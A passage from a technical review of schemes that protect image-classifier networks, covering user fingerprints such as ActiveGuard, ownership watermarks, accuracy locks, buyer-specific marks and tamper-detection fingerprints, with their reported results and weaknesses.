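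These rates measure how well the search works, and customers should see fewer failures. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the owner can test each fingerprint before issuing it and replace any that fail. A fingerprint that passes should keep passing unless the image or the model changes, and low-confidence responses are sensitive to changes in the model.

### Forgery by attackers who don't know the scheme

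*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, reports the same model accuracies as the workshop version and describes the fingerprints as "rare and specific" adversarial examples. It also reports resistance to three kinds of forgery that the workshop version doesn't cover: submitting ordinary test images, adversarial examples made with a fast one-step attack, or adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table shows how many of 10,000 attempts of each kind passed with 30 customers.

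| Forged input | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1 (0.01%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| One-step attack | 10 (0.10%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1 (0.01%) | 5 (0.05%) |

The rates are low, but an attacker needs only one success, because the same image will work again. At a rate of 0.10%, one success takes about a thousand attempts on average, so a service that uses this scheme should limit how often anyone can try.

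The attackers in these forgery tests also knew nothing about the mechanism or its settings, so they didn't aim for a particular confidence. In *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey with the same first author, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023) want such schemes to withstand attackers who know how the protection works. They also warn about collusion, in which customers work together or help outsiders get in, and the forgery tests don't cover that either.

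### Weaknesses in the design

The objections below are deductions from the published design, and Xue and colleagues did not test them.

The class helps the owner identify the customer but doesn't help keep strangers out. The authentication rule requires both a permitted class and a permitted confidence, but all ten classes are permitted, so every image meets the first requirement. The owner could leave some classes unassigned and reject images that the model puts in them, but this would reduce the number of customers the scheme can identify.

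The low forgery rates also don't apply to 200 customers. With 30 customers, the control layer accepts three intervals of width 0.02, which together cover 15% of the reserved range. With 200 customers, the intervals touch and cover nearly all of the range, from 0.09 to 0.49 with the listed confidences. If forged inputs were spread evenly over the range, about 6.7 times as many would pass, and the highest measured rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.67%.

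The increase could be much larger because forged inputs probably aren't spread evenly. With κ at zero, Carlini and Wagner's attack can stop where two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.50. If the remaining classes have a combined probability above 2%, the top confidence is below 0.49. An image with confidence 0.48 fails with 30 customers, since the nearest interval ends at 0.41, but passes with 200, without the attacker having to aim for any particular confidence.

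An attacker may not need a copy of the model. The attacker could blend a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8, starting with almost all 3 and adding a little more of the 8 each time. The model's probabilities change smoothly, so at some point its two leading classes must tie. If the steps are small enough, one of the blends may land in the accepted range. The attacker will notice, because the service stops giving random answers.

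Crowding can also cause the control layer to mistake one customer for another when a valid fingerprint drifts. Suppose a customer's confidence moves from 0.30 to 0.312 because the image file has changed slightly. With 30 customers, the check fails and the customer has to ask for a new fingerprint. With 200, the control layer accepts the image as belonging to the customer with confidence 0.32, so the owner's records show the wrong person using the service.

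A more basic problem is that any image with the right output passes, even one the owner didn't issue. A record that customer 23 logged in shows only that somebody submitted an image the model classified as a horse with a confidence of about 0.30. Even if customer 23 never lent or lost the fingerprint, that person could be a stranger who found another image with the same output.

Existing customers are in the best position to make such images because, once they have logged in, the service gives them genuine answers, perhaps with probabilities. A dishonest customer could alter an image until the model gives it another customer's class and confidence, then sell the image or use the service in that customer's name.

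If the check runs on the owner's server, the owner could compare the submitted file with the files issued to customers. A long random password would be even easier, and it would not limit the owner to 200 customers. An adversarial example has an advantage mainly when the check has to work without a list of customers.

Other schemes put the customer's identity into the image itself. *ActiveDaemon* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to hide a 127-bit string in every image a customer sends. Of these bits, 64 carry the identity, and the other 63 allow a second network to recover it even if up to ten bits have flipped. In principle, 64 bits are enough for about 18 quintillion customers. However, the owner has to train the protected model to respond to these hidden marks, whereas ActiveGuard can compute user fingerprints for a finished model.

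### Why the owner needs separate proof

ActiveGuard's user fingerprints can't prove who owns the model, because an owner's adversarial example looks no different from a customer's. Xue and colleagues therefore add a 13-digit watermark to the weights of one layer. A formula converts each marked weight into a digit. For the CIFAR-10 network, it multiplies the weight by ten and subtracts two, so a weight of 0.70 stands for 5.

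The watermark survived 50 rounds of fine-tuning in both networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, it also survived the removal of 90% of the weights in the marked layer, which reduced accuracy to 48%. In the digit network, removing 50% destroyed it, because pruning removes the smallest weights first and these represented the digits 0, 1 and 2 in the watermark. A watermark without those digits survived pruning.

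Xue and colleagues' claim that ActiveGuard is robust against fine-tuning and pruning refers to these watermark tests, which don't show whether user fingerprints still pass after the same changes. The owner also needs the suspect model's weights to read the watermark, and a thief is unlikely to hand them over.

### Verifying a model with specified probabilities

A chosen probability can also help identify a model that the owner can reach only through its prediction service. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the owner alters an image so that the protected model gives a particular wrong class a particular probability, such as 0.30. The owner then sends the image to the suspect model and checks whether it gives that class the same probability. The service has to return the full list of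 probabilities, not just the top class.

Unlike in ActiveGuard, where the model outputs the chosen class, the original class keeps the highest probability, so a photograph of a cat is still classified as a cat. This makes it harder for the company running the suspect model to notice the test and block it.

The owner can run the test alone or prove the result to a third party. For a proof, the third party chooses the image, the class and the probability. The owner makes the altered image, and the third party sends it to the suspect model. Sano and colleagues argue that only someone with full access to the model can meet such requests accurately.

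Under this arrangement, the false claims that Liu and colleagues studied are much harder to make, because the third party decides what response the input must produce.

#### How the search controls two probabilities

The usual step-by-step attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the target class more likely. If it runs long enough, the target's probability approaches 1 and the original class loses. Sano and colleagues add a second force that supports the original class. Let $s$ be the original class, $t$ the target class and $C(x,k)$ the model's loss for class $k$, which is low when the model considers $k$ likely. Each step is

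$$x_{N+1}=\text{Clip}\Big\{x_N-a\,\text{sign}\big(b_s\nabla_x C(x_N,s)+b_t\nabla_x C(x_N,t)\big)\Big\}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x C$ shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and $a$ is the step size. The weights $b_s$ and $b_t$ set how strongly the search favors each class. Clipping keeps every pixel within 0.05 of its original brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The weights $b_t$ and $b_s$ both start at 1. Every five steps, the program averages the target class's probability over the last five steps. If the average is too low, it adds 1 to $b_t$; otherwise it adds 1 to $b_s$. Once the average is within 0.5% of the chosen value, the program also halves the step size, and it stops when the steps become negligible. The two classes' probabilities end up adding to nearly 1, so if the target class has a probability of 0.30, the original class has about 0.70.

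#### Results on identical and different models

Sano and colleagues measure the error relative to the chosen probability:

$$D=\frac{|p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{suspect}}|}{p_{\text{target}}}$$

If the chosen probability is 0.30, a suspect model that gives 0.297 has an error of 0.01, and one that gives 0.003 has an error of 0.99. An error close to 1 usually means that the suspect model gives the target class a probability near zero, as expected for an unaltered photograph and a class picked at random from a thousand.

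Tests of the method on ImageNet used target confidences between 0.10 and 0.40 and several models from two families. For each model, 100 photographs were altered and sent to that model and to others. The error was close to 0 on the same model and close to 1 on every other model. One pair of models had the same design but different starting weights and training procedures, which makes it a useful test of uniqueness.

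The near-zero error on the same model mainly confirms that the search reached its target, because the "copy" in these tests was identical to the original. Sano and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned or pruned copies. They expect the method to work on slightly altered copies because adversarial examples can transfer between models, but a precise probability may be harder to preserve than a class.

Even a perfect result does not prove who trained the model, because anyone who has the weights, including the thief, can make these images. It shows only that whoever made them had the model. To prove ownership, the owner still needs a time-stamped commitment from before the dispute.

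An accuser might also be able to pass the test without the model's weights, though Sano and colleagues don't test this. The suspect service returns probabilities, so the accuser could make small changes to an image, keep those that bring the target class's probability closer to 0.30, and repeat. This could take a great many queries. A third party could make this harder by requesting many images at once and setting a short deadline.

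#### What image compression does to the result

Many services compress the images they receive. A follow-up paper, *Robust Ownership Verification of DNN Models Against JPEG Compression* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025), tested the altered images after saving them as JPEG files. The chosen probability was 0.30, but the average error on the same model rose to about 0.97, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. The error on a different model was between 0.99 and 1.00, so the test could barely distinguish the two models.

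This result also suggests a problem for ActiveGuard, which allows an error of only 0.01 in the confidence. A customer who saves a fingerprint as a JPEG could well be locked out or, if there are 200 customers, mistaken for another one.

Sano and colleagues solve the problem by compressing the image at every step of the search and adjusting it based on the probability the model gives after compression. If the quality setting matches the one used later, the average probability returns to about 0.30 and the error to about 0. Milder compression than expected makes the probability too high, and stronger compression makes it too low.

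An owner often doesn't know how a suspect service compresses its images. Sano and colleagues therefore send test images and adjust the quality setting until the average returned probability matches the target. This lets the owner fit the test to the suspect model's answers, which an accuser shouldn't normally be free to do. The risk seems small because only one setting changes, but the third party should choose new images for the verification after the owner has settled on a value.

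## Giving unauthorized users poor results, and what that proves

A user fingerprint has little value as a credential if the model works just as well without one. Owners therefore add a lock that lowers accuracy for anyone who lacks the credential. The lock can be in the weights, so that the network itself fails on ordinary inputs, or in a separate component that replaces the network's answers. Papers on such locks usually present the accuracy gap between authorized and unauthorized users as their main result, but that gap is little evidence of who used or copied a model.

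### A model trained to fail on ordinary images

*Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy* (Chen and Wu, 2018) describes a network that classifies an image correctly only after a transform module has added a small perturbation to it. Only authorized users have the module, so anyone else who submits an unmodified photograph gets a wrong answer. This reverses the usual effect of adversarial perturbations, which make an ordinary network misclassify images it would otherwise classify correctly.

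In a patent application for the method, *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks*, Wu and Chen (2020) give the loss that training minimizes:

$$E=\alpha E_p+\beta E_r+\gamma\,\|x_p-x_r\|$$

Here $x_r$ is the raw image and $x_p$ is the processed one. $E_p$ is the usual training loss on the processed image, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the right class. $E_r$ is the probability the model assigns to the right class on the raw image, so training pushes that probability toward zero. The last term keeps the perturbation small.

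Suppose the model gives the right class a probability of 90% on the processed image and 2% on the raw one. Then $E_p$ is about 0.11 and $E_r$ is 0.02. An ordinary network might give the right class 90% on both images, which would raise $E_r$ to 0.90.

Wu and Chen tried three kinds of module. The simplest adds one random pattern to every image, and another adds a single pattern optimized during training. The most complex uses a small network, called the generator, to compute a different perturbation for each image. With the generator, authorized users got 99.23% accuracy on MNIST and 90.61% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary networks of the same design. Unauthorized users got 0.23% and 0.78%.

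A single pattern is easy to steal, because anyone with the raw and processed versions of an image can subtract one from the other. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers who knew how the owner generated random patterns reached up to 79% accuracy without such a pair, by trying patterns of their own. The same attack reached only 5% against the generator. But attackers who trained an imitation of the generator on pairs of raw and processed images reached up to 82% with a tenth of the training set's pairs and 86% with all of them.

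Authorized users got 92.55% accuracy, and Wu and Chen count the remaining gap as resistance to the attack. That interpretation is generous, since a thief with 86% accuracy has most of what the owner sells. They also suggest building the module into a camera so that nobody sees both versions of the same picture.

### A control layer after the output

ActiveGuard uses a control layer to replace the network's answers with random ones, instead of training the network to fail. When a valid fingerprint arrives, the system reloads the model without the layer. The customer can then send ordinary images, whereas Chen and Wu's users have to process every image.

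Xue and colleagues report that authorized users get accuracies of 99.15% on MNIST and 91.46% on CIFAR-10, which are just the accuracies of the networks with the control layer removed. With the layer in place, accuracy fell to 8.92% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy at chance and below it

If a lock picks one of $K$ classes at random, it picks the right one with probability $1/K$, whatever the image shows. That is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. Answers that have nothing to do with the image therefore have an expected accuracy of $1/K$.

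The 8.92% on MNIST is a little too low to come from random answers. On 10,000 test images, random answers would average 10% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so a result this low would occur about once in 6,000 tests. The layer may have given the same answer every time. The MNIST test set contains 892 fives, so a layer that always answered 5 would score exactly 8.92%. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class, so any fixed answer would score exactly 10%. A fixed answer is as useless to an unauthorized user as a random one, but it makes it obvious that the model is locked.

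Chen and Wu's network scored 0.23% on MNIST, far below chance. It got 23 of 10,000 images right, where guessing would get about 1,000. A network can't avoid the right answer so consistently unless it has learned to recognize the right answer, so its wrong answers still contain information.

With only two classes, an unauthorized user could reverse every answer and have an excellent classifier. With ten classes, ruling out the network's answer leaves nine, so a guess is right only 11% of the time. The wrong answers reveal more if they follow a pattern. If the network calls nearly every cat a truck and nearly every ship a frog, a user with some labeled pictures can work out which right label each wrong one stands for. If the service returns probabilities, the right class might also be identifiable as the one with the lowest probability, since training pushed it toward zero. Wu and Chen tested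 neither possibility.

They do mention an alternative loss that spreads the probabilities evenly over the classes for unauthorized inputs. *SpanKey* (2026), a paper on models that need a secret key, describes a similar objective that worked badly. Accuracy with a wrong key was still 64%, and accuracy with the right key fell from 90% to 79%. This may be because evening out the probabilities doesn't necessarily change which class is most probable.

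Adding a "reject" class and training the model to choose it when the key was wrong worked much better. Accuracy fell to nearly zero with a wrong key and stayed at 90% with the right one. So accuracy far below chance means that the model was trained either to give wrong answers or to refuse, and its answers show which.

### Protecting a service and protecting a file

A control layer can protect a hosted service because customers never get the model itself. It does little to protect a stolen file, because the layer isn't part of the weights and a thief can delete it without losing accuracy. Chen and Wu build the protection into the weights, so a copied network still gives wrong answers on raw images. Their copied Fashion-MNIST networks scored between 0.6% and 1.6% on these images.

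Xue and colleagues compare ActiveGuard with two other locks that change the weights. Fan and colleagues add a passport layer after each convolutional layer, and the network works properly only when given the right passport, a secret input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.89% with the passport and about 10% without it. Adding these layers makes training much slower, and Xue and colleagues warn that an attacker with the original training data could tamper with the passports. Chakraborty and colleagues train a network to work only with a key stored in a trusted chip. Without the key, accuracy fell from about 90% to 9.37%, but the method requires every customer to have the chip.

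In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also tie the model to a chip, and they assume that the thief already has the model file. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond differently, and the owner turns that response into a pattern, called a trigger, that the device adds to every image. The owner trains the network on images that have the trigger and are labeled correctly, and on images that lack it and are given random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.13% with the trigger and 6.02% without it. Random wrong labels should also make the errors harder to convert back into correct answers.

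An unauthorized user who knows about the protection can search for a pattern that restores accuracy when added to the images. This search defeated the first version of the protection. The researchers then had the network classify many noisy versions of each image and take a majority vote, which makes it harder for an added pattern to change the result. With voting, the search reached only 9.25% accuracy, no better than the 9.47% without any pattern.

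A key can also consist of weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a scheme in which the owner makes the model unusable by replacing a small number of especially sensitive weights, and the key restores the original values. A customer who has unlocked the model then has the complete working model and could pass it on unlocked.

*LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) builds access control into a trained network without retraining it. A fixed adversarial perturbation disrupts the network's internal signals by default, and the system cancels it when an image contains a hidden 32-bit key. A ResNet-18 with the perturbation in 60% of the channels at one stage had 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the key and 13.6% without it.

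The lock largely prevented unauthorized users from distilling the model. A copy trained on 50,000 answers from the locked model reached 15% accuracy, compared with 85% for a copy of the unprotected model. The lock wouldn't stop an authorized user, who gets clean answers to train on.

The results are harder to interpret when a thief has the model file. Fine-tuning with a tenth of the training data brought the locked model's accuracy back to 52% and that of a model with passport layers to 55%. But a thief may not need to fine-tune. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can change the model's parameters could in theory find the protection and bypass it.

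Locks of this kind also exist for image generators, where a stolen model produces poor pictures without the key. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes these locks as much less developed than methods for proving ownership.

### What a gap in accuracy proves

The table shows the gap for six locks.

| Lock | Collection | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation from a generator | MNIST | 99.23% | 0.23% |
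| Perturbation from a generator | CIFAR-10 | 90.61% | 0.78% |
| ActiveGuard's control layer | MNIST | 99.15% | 8.92% |
| ActiveGuard's control layer | CIFAR-10 | 91.46% | 10% |
| Passport layers | CIFAR-10 | 90.89% | about 10% |
| Key in a trusted chip | CIFAR-10 | about 89.54% | 9.37% |
| Trigger from a chip | CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 6.02% |
| Perturbation inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 13.6% |

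Each gap shows that the lock worked in the test, against users who did nothing to get around it. The differences in the last column are weak evidence of which lock is strongest, because a lock listed at 0.78% may be easier to break than one listed at 10%. Both make the model useless to an unauthorized user who simply sends images.

The gap in accuracy doesn't show who made a query, because anyone who uses the fingerprint gets the same accuracy, whether they are the customer, a colleague who borrowed it or a thief who copied it. With ActiveGuard, the images a user submits later don't contain the fingerprint, so the owner needs ordinary session records to connect them with a customer.

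Poor accuracy can't identify a model, because any ten-class classifier that answers at random scores about 10%. The cause might be a lock, a software fault, an untrained network or the images themselves. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) describes a way to recode images so that only one authorized model can classify them accurately. On recoded ImageNet images, one such model scored 80.2%, compared with its original 80.3%, while unlocked networks with the same design but different weights scored between 0.0% and 1.2%.

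High accuracy on specially prepared inputs is better evidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier should do well on raw images and perhaps also on slightly perturbed ones. If a suspect model classifies 90% of images correctly with the owner's secret perturbation and less than 1% without it, the model very probably derives from the owner's. The owner would still have to run the same test on independent models, as with any model fingerprint.

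A control layer can even hide a stolen model. Suppose a thief adds one to an online service and gives credentials only to paying customers. If the owner submits fingerprint inputs without a credential, the service returns random answers and the match rate is about 10%, even if the model is an exact copy. A mismatch is evidence against copying only if the owner ran the test as a customer.

In their 2023 survey, Xue and colleagues propose criteria that go well beyond accuracy. They include measures of normal use, such as the cost, the number of customers and how often valid credentials pass, as well as resistance to attacks such as altering credentials or reverse-engineering the protection mechanism. By these criteria, ActiveGuard's tests cover normal use fairly well but cover attacks on its user fingerprints much less. Xue and colleagues list 17 active protection schemes, eight of which can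 tell customers apart, and describe research on attacks against these schemes as lacking.

Pei and colleagues later tested some of these attacks. They gave an attacker 500 images with and without the hidden key, and none of the forged images passed. After 50 rounds of adjusting the image to survive JPEG compression, 99.8% of the keys still worked at quality 80 and 85.6% at quality 60.

Such tests don't help with credential sharing, since a shared credential is genuine. In *Locket*, a paper on paid features in language models, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) make the same objection to models that unlock with a password. Their system instead relies on the provider's existing account login. People can share logins too, but the provider can limit simultaneous use or close the account.

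### The owner's watermark

To embed ActiveGuard's 13-digit watermark, which identifies the owner where user fingerprints can't, Xue and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss $L_0$:

$$L=L_0+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(d_k-\text{map}(v_k)\big)^2$$

Here $d_k$ is the $k$th digit of the watermark, $v_k$ is the weight that stores it, and $n$ is the number of digits. The function "map" scales the layer's range of weights to the range 0 to 9. The penalty pulls each chosen weight toward the value for its digit, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. To read the watermark, the owner applies the same function to the same weights and rounds the results.

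The watermark survived fine-tuning but failed under pruning in LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network. This failure is serious because removing half the weights lowered accuracy only from 99.15% to 98.89%, so a thief could erase the mark with little loss of accuracy. The version with no digit below 3 survived 90% pruning, by which point accuracy had fallen to 85%.

The watermark could also support a false claim of ownership, which Xue and colleagues don't discuss. The owner chooses which weights store the digits, and the marked layer has 150 positions in LeNet-5 and 576 in the CIFAR-10 network. If all ten digits occur somewhere in the same layer of an unrelated model, an accuser who can read its weights can pick 13 positions that spell any number. The watermark is therefore evidence only if the owner committed to the number, the positions and the mapping before seeing the suspect model.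 If all three are fixed and the weights are spread evenly over the digits, an unrelated model would match about once in ten trillion cases.

### What each trace leads to

If every customer received the same file, none of these marks shows which customer leaked it, so each copy needs its own mark. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar fine-tune each buyer's copy until its weights contain a different code.

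Several buyers might average the weights of their copies to obscure their codes. DeepMarks therefore uses codes in which the positions where all the participants have a 1 identify the group. In an example with seven buyers, buyer 6 has the code 1100110 and buyer 7 has 1110001. Averaging their copies leaves 1100000, which has a 1 only where both codes do, and no other combination of buyers gives that result.

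With codes for 31 buyers, the method identified every member of groups of up to five and flagged nobody else. This still held after fine-tuning and after the removal of 99% of the weights. With larger groups, the detection rate eventually fell to 19% and the method flagged innocent buyers. The owner has to read the suspect model's weights to find the code. A distilled copy has new weights, so it shouldn't contain the code.

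The owner can check some marks by querying the model, without needing its weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes giving each distributed copy its own set of answers to certain trigger inputs, generated from that user's secret key. The survey describes a similar scheme by Wang and colleagues, who train a different hidden response into each buyer's copy.

| Trace | Leads to | Leaves open |
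|---|---|---|
| Match with a model fingerprint | The protected model as the source | Who copied it |
| Valid user fingerprint | The account it was issued to | Who actually used it |
| Mark unique to one copy | The buyer who received that copy | Whether the buyer leaked it or lost it |

If a new service matches an owner's model fingerprint far more often than any independent model does, that is evidence that the service uses a copy, but it doesn't identify who took it. If the service's model also contains the code for buyer 17, the copy very probably came from the file that buyer 17 received. Buyer 17 may have sold the file, or someone may have broken into their server. The owner would need contracts, access logs or payment records to find out which.

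## How easily a fingerprint should break when the model changes

A code hidden in a leaked file is useful only if it survives the thief's changes to the file. An owner who pays a company to host a model instead needs a test that fails as soon as the company changes the weights. In *DeepAuth*, Lao, Zhao and colleagues compare these two needs to two kinds of watermark on photographs. A robust watermark survives filters and format conversion, so it can show where a picture came from. Compressing or resizing the picture destroys a fragile watermark, so an intact one shows that nobody has altered the picture.

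Suppose a company removes a third of an image classifier's weights. The owner's fingerprint inputs should still produce the recorded answers if the company stole the classifier, but at least one answer should change if the owner hired the company to run the full model. A customer who logs in with a user fingerprint needs the model to return the same class as before, with a confidence within 0.01 of the issued value. There is little reason to expect a pruned model to do this, because the owner computed the user fingerprint for one exact set of weights.

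Cao and colleagues want to recognize a pruned copy even if it disagrees on some inputs, so an ownership test needs a threshold below 100%. In a tamper test, one changed answer in a hundred is enough to show that the model was altered. The designer of a tamper test doesn't have to balance robustness against uniqueness, because altered copies and unrelated models should both give different answers from the original.

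Fingerprint inputs lie at very different distances from the decision boundary, depending on the method. IPGuard lets the owner require the target class's logit to lead by 10 or more. Lao and colleagues adjust their inputs until the logits of the wrong and right classes differ by less than 0.0005.

### Sensitive samples

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) explains why customers can't verify a hosted model by comparing its hash with the original's, the usual check for a file. They never see the file, and a dishonest host can report the original's hash. The host may also have a reason to cheat, since it could save storage by running a compressed model while charging for the full one. The paper cites a method that shrinks a well-known image network to a 49th of its size and lowers its accuracy by only 0.33%.

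An intruder could do more harm with a change that ordinary test photographs would rarely reveal. In one example, a face-recognition model works normally until somebody puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then it identifies that person as "A. J. Buckley".

He and colleagues instead send the host a few sensitive samples, which are images altered so that the model's output depends as strongly as possible on its weights. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the answer of a fixed model, a sensitive sample is meant to give a different answer from the recorded one when somebody changes the model.

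The customer doesn't know which weights an attacker will change, or by how much. For a small change $\Delta w$, however, each output $f_i$ changes by approximately

$$f_i(W+\Delta w,x)-f_i(W,x)\approx\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\cdot\Delta w$$

The gradient $\partial f_i/\partial W$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and Lee therefore look for the image that makes these gradients largest in total:

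$$\max_x\;\sum_i\left\|\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\|x-v_0\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $v_0$ is an ordinary photograph, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the altered image may differ from it. The pixels must also stay within the normal brightness range. The search changes the photograph step by step and took an average of 3.2 seconds per image.

A large gradient makes a visible change likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of an output with respect to them is (3, 4). Changing the weights by (0.1, 0) raises the output by 0.3. Changing them by (0.08, −0.06), a step of the same length, leaves the output unchanged because 3 × 0.08 and 4 × 0.06 cancel.

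A single sample also can't test every weight. A neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, often outputs zero for a given image. The weights that multiply this output in the next layer then have no effect, so an attacker could change them unnoticed.

### Covering the neurons with a few samples

The customer therefore needs samples that activate different neurons. He and colleagues generate 500 samples, list the neurons that each one activates, and select a few as follows:

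1. Take the sample that activates the most neurons.
2. Among the remaining samples, take the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.
3. Repeat until the set has the desired size.

If the first sample covers eight neurons and three candidates would add four, eight and three new ones, the greedy search picks the second candidate next. This search is fast but doesn't always find the best set.

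He et al. tested four kinds of tampering. One planted the trigger in the face recognizer. Two made a traffic-sign classifier misread stop signs, one as any other sign and the other as a 100 km/h speed limit. The last compressed a CIFAR-10 classifier to a quarter of its size and retrained it to keep its accuracy. A test detected the tampering if the top class changed for at least one sample. The table shows the percentage of tests that missed the tampering.

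| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compression | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

With eight samples, the detection rate is at least 99.96% for every kind of tampering. The selection clearly helps, since two samples both missed compression 15.56% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% expected if they missed it independently.

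Ordinary images can also detect tampering, but the customer needs many more of them. To miss the speed-limit attack at most once in 100 million tests, the customer needs 309 ordinary images or 3 sensitive samples. The ratio is smaller for compression, at 502 ordinary images to 31 sensitive samples.

The test is easier when the service returns more information. A single sample missed 5.93% of the models with a hidden trigger when the service returned only the top class, 0.43% when it also returned that class's probability to two decimal places, and none when it returned the three most probable classes.

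All four attacks changed the last layer, and He and colleagues computed the gradients only for that layer's weights. A change confined to earlier layers could still alter the answers, but the search didn't optimize the samples to reveal it.

They also considered an attacker who generates their own sensitive samples and trains the altered model to produce the correct outputs for them. This made the tampering easier to detect. For the attack that turns a stop sign into any other sign, the share of one-sample tests that missed the tampering fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, apparently because the extra training moved the weights further from the original.

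### When an honest host fails the test

He and colleagues promise zero false positives because an unchanged network always gives the same answer to the same image. This promise doesn't cover changes the host makes to an image before it reaches the network. A service might compress uploads, for example, and compression was enough to ruin the chosen probabilities in Sano and colleagues' tests. Compression could also make a tamper test fail on a model that nobody had touched, so the customer should first send a few samples through the host's full system while the model is known to be intact.

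Different hardware may also round numbers slightly differently, which could change the predicted class for an input where two classes are almost tied. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and they have separate tamper tests, such as *RESF* by Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025).

### Inputs where many classes meet

Even when the gradient is large, a change to the model can shift its probabilities without changing the top class. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.80, a service that reports only the top class still returns "cat". Later methods therefore use inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change in probability is enough to change the class.

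In *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) aim to let anyone run the check, not just the owner. Their method, later called PublicCheck, uses a generative network to find images near the boundary between two classes and needs only the model's answers to do so.

In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) object that a model that can only be queried may already have been altered when the fingerprints are made. Their method, IBSF, instead uses the model's weights, which the owner already has. It looks for images where many classes meet and tries to make the leading classes equally probable. IrisFP uses the same region to verify ownership, but it keeps its target class's probability a set amount above the others.

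The owner takes the $K$ most probable classes for an ordinary image and alters the image slightly to maximize

$$H(x)=-\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

This is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, computed over only the chosen classes. With ten classes and $K=10$, it is about 0.33 if two classes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 2.30 if all ten have 10%. For $K$ of three or more, it is largest when each chosen class has a probability of $1/K$, which leaves nothing for the other classes. For $K=2$, it is largest when each chosen class has about 37%, the value that maximizes $-p\log p$, and the other classes share the remaining 26%.

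Bai and colleagues prove that sensitivity grows with $K$, assuming that tampering is as likely to raise a probability as to lower it. They define sensitivity as the average cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering. Under their assumption, the changes average out to zero, leaving the entropy of the original probabilities, which is $\log K$ when $K$ classes tie.

The proof is less useful than it looks, because cross-entropy isn't zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. An input on which ten classes tie would have a cross-entropy of $\log 10$ even if nobody had changed the model. The proof shows that the probabilities are most even at such a point, but not how often the answer will change.

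A simpler argument leads to the same advice. Suppose $K$ classes are almost tied and tampering shifts their logits at random, independently and by similar amounts. The class that was barely ahead stays ahead with probability $1/K$, so one query detects the change with probability $1-1/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

The measured rates were lower but followed the same pattern. In the hardest CIFAR-10 case, an attack that changed the model's answer for individual images, one query detected 35.7% of the tampering with $K=2$ and 65.2% with $K=10$. If queries succeed or fail independently, five of them miss the change about 11% of the time at the lower rate and 0.5% at the higher one:

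$$P(\text{miss})=(1-s)^n$$

Here $s$ is the detection rate of one query and $n$ is the number of queries. With five queries and a large enough $K$, IBSF detected every altered model in the experiments. The experiments covered six kinds of tampering on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, with 1,000 tests for each kind. PublicCheck and sensitive samples missed some of the subtler changes.

In one situation, with one query and $K=2$, IBSF detected 3.7 percentage points fewer of the CIFAR-10 models with a hidden trigger than sensitive samples did, probably because that attack changes the last layer heavily. With $K=10$, it detected up to 16.7 points more. It was also much faster on large networks. For one with 306 million weights, each fingerprint took about 8 seconds, compared with 193 for a sensitive sample and 18 for PublicCheck.

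Bai and colleagues also gave a simulated attacker 1,000 IBSF fingerprints. The attacker altered the model while keeping its answers to all of them the same, so those 1,000 eventually detected nothing. Fingerprints the attacker hadn't seen lost only about 10% of their detection rate. An owner who runs regular checks should therefore keep some fingerprints unused.

### Steep boundaries

IBSF considers only how close the classes are, while sensitive samples consider only how fast the outputs change. SDBF, which Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *SDBF*, combines the two by looking for places where the boundary is steep, meaning that the outputs there change quickly when the weights do. For the logits $z$ of the $K$ leading classes, it minimizes

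$$\text{Var}(z)-\lambda\|z\|_2$$

The variance is zero when the logits are equal, so the first term pushes the classes toward a tie. The second term favors large logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Both goals can be met at once, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

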